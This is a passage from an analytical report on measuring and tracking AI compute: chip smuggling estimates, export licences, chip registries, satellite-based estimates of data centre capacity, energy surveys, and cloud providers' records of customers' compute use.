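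Traders also make false declarations. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). In October Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025. That year the United States asked it to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Permits can give the government a count of AI chips that the product codes cannot, but only for traders who apply.

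### Export licences as a source of counts

Governments can require exporters to state the model, quantity and end user of the chips they ship. The US rule of 15 January 2026 also collects figures on domestic sales (Federal Register, 2026). It covers chips exported from the United States to China and Macau, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences at the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse applications for these exports. It now decides them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

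To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H200 this gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The rule also limits the combined TPP of each product's exports to China and Macau to 50% of the combined TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale there. Every unit of a model normally has the same TPP, so the cap in effect limits the number of chips. If US customers have received 600,000 units, China and Macau may receive up to 300,000. The exporter therefore has to tell BIS how many units have gone to US customers, a number that chip makers seldom publish.

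This is a limited source of statistics. BIS receives figures only for chip models that someone applies to export, which excludes the newest and fastest chips. The total is cumulative, so it includes chips that have since broken or moved. Applicants supply the figures, although BIS says it will routinely check them. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves, but it may test only a sample, and it does so to confirm the chips' performance. A licence covers what a company may ship, so BIS has to match it with export declarations to learn what the company did ship.

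Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American buyers. Outsiders can check this roughly with Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, which translates chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers they use. To address what happens after delivery, the exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any intended remote users from China and several other countries. A separate US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access more broadly. BIS estimates that an application takes 29.7 minutes, but this figure is for the general licence form and can hardly cover gathering all this evidence.

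### How many chips go astray

Licence data by definition excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a wide range, by combining evidence from both ends of the trade. Indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate channels suggest about 530,000 H100e, after adjustments for false allegations and undetected cases. Reports from the Chinese resale market suggest about 700,000, based on the number of sellers and the volume each handles. Every smuggled chip should appear in both totals, so their closeness is encouraging, but both have very wide ranges and some cases appear in both sets of evidence.

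The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for about nine tenths of that. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered, and this guess accounts for much of the width of the final range. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in trade data and six months of government records, and considers its result almost certainly too low.

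Other estimates are similar, but their agreement adds little confidence because they are not independent. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 also started from the CNAS figure.

The trade gap that Juniewicz found is a better check because it comes from different records. At the same ratio of dollars to computing power as in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion of servers would be about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the median estimate, which is plausible for one route among several. If the median is right, counting smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 from just over 5% to about 9%. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership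 data in April 2026.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would replace much of this estimation with bookkeeping. Owners would register each AI chip by serial number and site, and report every sale or move. Inspectors could use it in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since chips can sit in a warehouse, but a registry would require the owner to report where they are.

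Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the serial numbers registered at a site. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares inspections with location checks built into the hardware. Governments could begin inspections at once, using visits to count chips and cameras to make sure that none leave, but inspectors need access to the buildings. In a location check, servers in known places send a signed message to the chip, or to a small processor added beside it, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the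 message was sent must come from within 600 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A location check is less intrusive than a visit because it can reveal only a chip's general location.

The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device and answer from the approved location while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Both approaches also depend on a complete starting list, from owners' reports or from monitoring the factories, because nobody would notice if an unregistered chip went missing.

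US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. The January 2026 rule has no such condition and relies on the buyer's security measures and customer checks. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Location verification does not require a kill switch, so this objection is stronger against some designs than others. But any added function that responds to outside messages gives attackers another target, and foreign buyers may not believe that it reports only the chip's location.

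Chips already in use are a further difficulty, because most would need new software or an added processor. This problem will shrink quickly if the world's stock of chips keeps tripling every year, because today's chips will make up only a ninth of it in two years.

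## Locating data centres and measuring their capacity

Sales and customs records give a rough number of AI chips per country, but a grid planner or an inspector needs to know which buildings the chips are in. Outsiders have found many of these buildings with satellite images and public documents. Governments can also ask the operators. The European Union already does this and the United States plans to, both to improve energy statistics rather than to track AI.

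### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the open-source method in enough detail for a government to copy it. The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a commercial database, and these often give only a town or a county. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A search can also turn up other companies' sites, as when the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

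From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies data centres by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts also have to allow for local differences in design. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put the substation indoors, and in China a building often covers it.

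The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Identifying equipment requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, and counting the small fans on a chiller requires about 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a government could afford to photograph every large site it knows of several times a year.

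*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's record of the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how the dating works. It puts the start of land clearing for the first two of eight buildings around the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers, the machines that remove heat from the cooling system. On 26 September the building looked finished and had cars neatly parked outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Four days later the site's developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live.

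A data centre can look finished before its chips are running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in March 2026, but in late April Oracle, which owns the chips, put the operating capacity at 200 MW, about what the first two buildings could supply. Epoch AI therefore allowed another month for buildings 3 and 4 to start operating. In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. Epoch AI now counts all eight, at 824 MW of IT power, but a quarter of that figure is an extrapolation, because it dated the last two buildings by assuming that they would take as long as building 3 had.

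### What permits add

Developers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for a data centre because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. One notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment would allow a site to add 76 emergency generators of two types and three special-purpose engines, and would also permit 24 cooling towers with two cells each. Gas turbines also need a permit, whether they supply main or backup power.

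Operators often install enough backup generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so adding up the generators' capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power capacity. This is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centres, because many now have far less backup than their peak demand, and counting generators alone would underestimate their capacity.

Permits describe plans, which can shrink, grow or slip, while images show what has been built so far. Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, needs to be tracked with both, because work on its second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW of total power at the site by late 2027, but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projected 2.26 GW of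 IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that would be 2.7 GW in total, so the forecast had become smaller and later in eight months.

### From cooling units to power

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity varies with features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then applies two formulas:

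IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A data centre's cooling equipment has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the IT equipment. Its total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit document for the building gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which provides an independent check. Engineers conventionally allow three gallons a minute for each cooling tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4.396 kilowatts (kW):

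144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling, and the IT power has to be lower. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would correspond to between 175 MW and 210 MW of IT power.

### From power to chips

The next step divides the site's IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of everything around it:

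number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the memory, ordinary processors and networking inside the server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside it. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two multiply to about 1.74. Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power, and the chips in these servers draw up to 1.2 kW each:

103,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

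This is close to the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI believes the first building holds. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the building has roughly 125,000 H100e.

Most operators do not disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI has to guess the type from what the owner was buying at the time. It assumes that chips enter service three months after they are sold. It would therefore assign a mix of two TPU generations to a Google data centre that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025.

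A wrong guess about which chips a data centre uses can cause a larger error than a mistake in the cooling model. With H100s, 100 MW of IT power supports about 69,000 H100e, but with the GB200 servers used at Abilene it supports about 120,000. The estimates also risk being circular, because Epoch AI's figures for the chips that Amazon and xAI own draw partly on its analysis of their data centres. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the parts of the ownership data that do not depend on that analysis.

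Researchers have disagreed about how much this method can measure. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no image shows the chips, but considers images good enough to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The formulas support both views, because images give a usable figure for power but the chip count depends on other information.

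### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 MW and 140 MW. The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had some other reference. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

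The best protection against error is to use several sources for the same site. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 MW to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The highest estimate was almost 1.4 times the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the world's best-documented AI data centres.

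Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. When Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Wisconsin site, it got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same visible fans. A less obvious error, such as estimating 120 MW for a 60 MW site, could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI now puts the Wisconsin site's current IT power at 369 MW and no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for that figure.

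The method can also miss cooling entirely. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become rarer as chips are packed more densely, but its model does not currently cover them.

Epoch AI's coverage of data centres has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) started with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44%, and by December, 99 sites with 46%. The 90% interval around the latest share, 30% to 79%, is wide partly because the world total comes from the chip sales estimates.

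The latest additions raised coverage by only two percentage points, perhaps because Epoch AI had already covered the largest sites and the world's stock of chips kept growing. Some of the missing compute is in sites that opened before 2024, most of which the database deliberately leaves out. The rest includes sites that nobody has reported and many with less than 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute. Within its own borders, a government can look up grid connections and building permits without waiting for a news story.

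### Doing this in China

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess because fewer documents are available. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its compute for Epoch AI, mainly from satellite images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate, whereas an estimate based on floor space would have included them.

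That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment and an estimated 286 MW of IT power. The researchers looked for signs of activity to find out which were running. One image showed condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving while the satellite took the picture. Parked cars helped date another building. By August 2026, three of the four appeared to be in operation.

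Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the fourth building's opening date from a local government announcement that the operator had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September. It allows three more months for installing servers, which puts the opening in late December 2026. The notice served some of the same purpose as a permit in Texas, so official documents in China can help, although analysts cannot count on finding them.

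The campus's cooling could support at most 286 MW. Epoch AI applies a 76% occupancy rate, the share of server racks reportedly occupied across the wider Horinger development area, and estimates about 170 MW for the three buildings in operation. Many data centres in that area aren't Huawei's, so this correction could be well off for any one building.

To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips enter service four months after sale. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. This range is much wider than the one for power alone because it also depends on assumptions about chips and occupancy. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of their estimate for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

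Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales and found that the campus would have taken about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, which they consider plausible. The result can also be used to check other estimates of Huawei's total. The US Commerce Department's estimate for 2025, discussed above, was only 200,000 Ascend chips, and this campus alone would hold more than half that number. If images of a few other large sites gave similar results, the Commerce Department's figure would be hard to defend as a count of all Huawei's chips. This evidence is indirect, though, because images cannot confirm that the racks contain Ascend chips.

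### The planned American survey

The US government has no complete count of the electricity used by the country's data centres. The usual estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of computing equipment, models how much electricity each type of device uses in a year, and simulates the cooling. An earlier report from the laboratory put consumption in 2023 at about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of the US total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The 2026 report projects a share of between 9.5% and 15.3% in 2030, a range so wide that utilities have little way of knowing how much demand to plan for.

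The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began testing a survey of data centres' energy use in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It planned to ask each company about at least one site, using web forms in the two states and interviews around the capital. The survey was voluntary and covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling.

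On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre in the country designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The agency expects 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). At the power needs used above, 1 MW supports about 700 H100s, so the threshold would include almost any site of interest for AI. The survey would fill much of the gap that satellites leave below 100 MW. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that the definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Without such a rule, operators might report the same campus as one site or as eight.

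The form is still a proposal. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, after which the form needs federal approval. The EIA wants to run the survey later that year, asking about 2026. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice and no statement on whether companies must answer, although Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) had announced in April that the EIA planned a mandatory survey. Whether the survey is mandatory matters for coverage, because the operators with the most to hide can ignore a voluntary form. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so the survey's value for tracking individual sites would depend on who inside government may see the answers.

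### Registers of large electricity users

Grid operators need to know about large users because a data centre that suddenly disconnects can destabilise the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, is therefore preparing to register large computing sites. Its April 2026 draft required registration only for sites with a connection serving at least 20 MW at 60 kilovolts or more and at least 1 MW of computing load, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026).

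In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, gave NERC until the end of 2026 to file standards and registration criteria (FERC, 2026). NERC released revised drafts for comment and an initial ballot in August (Henry and Quigley, 2026, *Texas RE Update*). By early December the thresholds in the proposed standards were 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to 商傳媒. The April draft could have covered the earlier example of a 20,000-chip H100 cluster, which needs 35 MW, but the later thresholds would exclude it.

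商傳媒 also describes a register for the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States. FERC has approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers with loads of 50 MW or more. The same article reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of electricity companies. If so, the EIA could check figures from the sites' operators against figures from their electricity suppliers.

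Utilities' registers of large electricity connections help locate data centres, but they are a weak measure of AI computing capacity. A large load might be a cryptocurrency mine, and the listed customer may be a developer or landlord that owns no chips. However, utilities know about a new connection years before the building is visible in satellite images. A government that could link the registers to building permits would have a list of future sites, which outside researchers have to piece together from press reports.

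### The European reporting scheme

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a common European database. A 2024 Commission regulation specifies what they must report. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May for the previous calendar year. Sites used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt.

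Operators give the location, owner and operator of each site, its floor area and its installed IT power. They also report total electricity use and the computing equipment's share of it, from which the Commission can calculate the PUE. Other fields cover water, reused waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic, and the capacity of servers and storage. The server capacity figure is a poor guide to what AI chips can do, because it relies on a benchmark designed for ordinary servers.

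Low compliance has been the scheme's main weakness. In the first round, little more than a third of the data centres that the Commission expected to report did so. That is a share of sites, so it cannot be compared with Epoch AI's 46%, which is a share of computing capacity. If the large operators reported, the reports would cover much more than a third of Europe's capacity, but the Commission cannot assume this and has to identify the missing sites before treating the totals as complete.

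The Commission publishes aggregate figures for countries and the EU, and the regulation keeps those for individual sites confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except trade and business secrets. Outside researchers therefore cannot use the database to check an estimate for a particular building. Officials with access could, and comparing a few dozen reports with satellite estimates would test both with little effort.

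### Why energy surveys do not reveal AI compute

Even a perfect electricity survey would measure AI compute poorly, because chips differ widely in how much computing they do per watt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five sites, including those in its *Google Omaha* and its overview of the largest data centres.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
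| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports more than two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger. Computing per megawatt also changes at a single site when the owner installs newer chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha's IT power to grow by two thirds and its compute to grow four and a half times by the third quarter of 2028. A survey that measured only electricity would miss most of the growth in compute.

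Annual electricity consumption is a poor guide to capacity. A 100 MW site that opens on 1 July uses about as much electricity that year as a 50 MW site that runs all year at the same level of use. Many data centres also run AI servers alongside machines that store files or host websites, and operators have no reason to report the two separately on an energy form.

A few more questions would close most of this gap. The most valuable would ask how many AI chips of each model were installed on 31 December, since officials could convert the answers into H100e. The form should also ask who owns the chips, how much of the IT power serves AI equipment, when each building went into service, and how much capacity the operator expects to add in the next two years. Landlords may not know which chips their tenants have installed, so the tenants would have to receive the form as well. An identification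 number for each building, used by both landlord and tenant, would keep officials from counting the same chips twice.

A government could then check an operator's chip count against its electricity figures. By the formula above, 20,000 H100s and the equipment around them need 29 MW, so they can use at most 254 gigawatt-hours in a year. If an operator declared 20,000 H100s but 350 gigawatt-hours of IT electricity for the year, at least 96 gigawatt-hours must have gone to other equipment. That equipment might be ordinary servers or undeclared AI chips, and an inspector could visit the site to find out which.

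## Finding out who uses rented compute

A register of every AI chip, its building and its owner would not show who trains models on the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own enormous stocks of chips, but they use them for ordinary business, such as recommending adverts, as well as for their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google also rents some of its chips to Anthropic. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

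Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute if the developer discloses enough about its power supply or its spending. For developers that don't, a government has to ask the companies that rent out the chips.

### An estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reported this capacity as electrical power, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the last figure into a number of chips.

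OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and nearly all its chips come from Nvidia. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia had been selling shortly before. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 needs 1,453 watts. A Blackwell chip needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. The average for the mix is then:

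(1.48 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per MW

1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 1.74 million, probably a little lower because it also includes some older A100s. The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of this uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the power of whole facilities. One reason it favors IT power is that the other reading gives a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. This reasoning is slightly circular, since the model is supposed to estimate the total.

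An estimate from OpenAI's spending is a useful check on the power-based estimate because it does not use the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the hourly price of renting an H100. The result is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The two methods differ by only 6%, but this must be partly luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

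A third clue is Nvidia's statement in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. Nvidia gave no number, so the statement supports the estimate only loosely. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 13% of all the Nvidia computing power sold by then.

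A government that copied this method would have to decide what counts as OpenAI's compute. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on hardware that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's rented fleet. Epoch AI leaves this hardware out because OpenAI does not pay for it. Anthropic does pay when Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its models, so Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total. The accounting is defensible, but officials looking for early warning of a powerful model would do better to ask who can redirect the chips to research, and to apply the same rule to every developer.

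The estimate is also nearly a year old. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

### Developers that disclose less

Anthropic has published no comparable series, and the main evidence for its capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors. OpenAI estimated in the memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to skew this figure, so Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

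Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, which is low if Anthropic had three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers both explanations possible but cannot tell how much each contributes.

Data-centre evidence gives a rough minimum for how much compute a customer uses. Amazon had about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at a campus in Indiana that it is widely reported to have built for Anthropic. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably serves Anthropic too. Satellite images can help to identify a user when one customer takes a whole campus, but not when many customers share a building.

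For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had only spending to go on. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 for each hour of an H100e:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100e

The price is a guess based on the rental market. At $1.50 an hour the same spending would rent 272,000 H100e, and at $2.50 only 163,000. A tax authority or competition regulator that could see the contract would know the actual price.

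The estimates for the five developers that Epoch AI covers show how much difference the quality of the evidence makes:

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
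| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The intervals are widest for the two laboratories inside Google and Meta. Outsiders have decent estimates of how many chips those companies own, but very little evidence of how the chips are divided between the laboratory, other business and paying customers. A rule that covered only rented compute would not address this problem, because the laboratories do not rent their chips.

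The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, out of perhaps 16 million running worldwide at the time. Nobody publishes an estimate of who used the other 10 million. A developer outside the five could rent 50,000 H100s, twice as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and take up only 0.3% of the world's capacity. If that developer disclosed nothing, its use might not appear in any public source.

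### What a cloud provider can see

Companies that rent out chips know much of what Epoch AI has to infer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these providers could tell a government without reading their customers' work. Providers already collect information for billing, marketing, running their hardware efficiently and meeting legal duties. At a minimum, they have billing details and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware.

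They can use this to calculate how much compute a customer has used. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, the bill will show 43.2 million chip-hours. The chips' theoretical peak over that time, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the upper limit for any training run on them. The true figure could be far lower, as it was for A.X K1. A provider that records how busy its chips are can narrow the range.

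Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell what broad type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or inference. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for inference rises and falls with the number of users. Customers could try to disguise these patterns to hide a training run, and the paper lists making detection robust to such evasion among the unsolved problems.

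A provider needs direct access to a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trains on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. The paper suggests that "confidential computing" might one day let customers prove such things without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. Even the information that providers already hold is commercially sensitive, so customers' privacy is an issue from the start.

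### Providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks and airlines. Banks must verify their customers' identities, keep records and act against illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers and sometimes refuse them boarding. A cloud provider would similarly protect the models on its servers from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules. Reporting to the government would be a separate duty, set by law.

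A tracking system needs the records and the verification most. If developers had to declare their large training runs, a regulator could check each declaration against the chip-hours the provider recorded, rather than rely on the developer's word. An undeclared run would appear as a large bill with no matching declaration.

The proposal covers only customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It also applies to companies that supply their own compute, so a developer could not avoid being covered by calling its use internal. It does not cover services that only let customers use a ready-made model.

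This would be much cheaper than questioning every business that rents a server, and most of the data already exist. The main difficulty is that no provider sees all of a large customer's compute. Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave would each report part of Anthropic's, and the government could add up the parts only if all four used the same identifier for the customer. Resale could also lead the government to count the same chips twice. If Google rented chips from SpaceX and then rented them to Anthropic, SpaceX would report Google as the user and Google would report Anthropic.

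Some providers also have close ties to the developers they would be checking. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates oversight, and it is a good reason for a government to audit the records from time to time. They also expect the scheme to fail unless several countries adopt it, because developers could move their work to a country with weaker checks.

### The American customer-identification proposal

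A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to verify who its customers are. The US government tried to introduce one for cloud computing under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run a customer-identification programme for foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model.

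American customers would have been exempt from both duties. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record the largest domestic users as well, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American laboratory. The exemption would also have made the records less useful for government statistics, because most leading developers are American.

The Commerce Department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in place.

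Customer checks have since returned through export licences. The Trump administration has applied many of these checks country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, when it authorised chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it announced that the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The January 2026 export rule also requires exporters to list certain remote users. The government learns about users this way only when someone needs a licence, and the requirements may differ between licences.

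### The November 2026 rule on remote access

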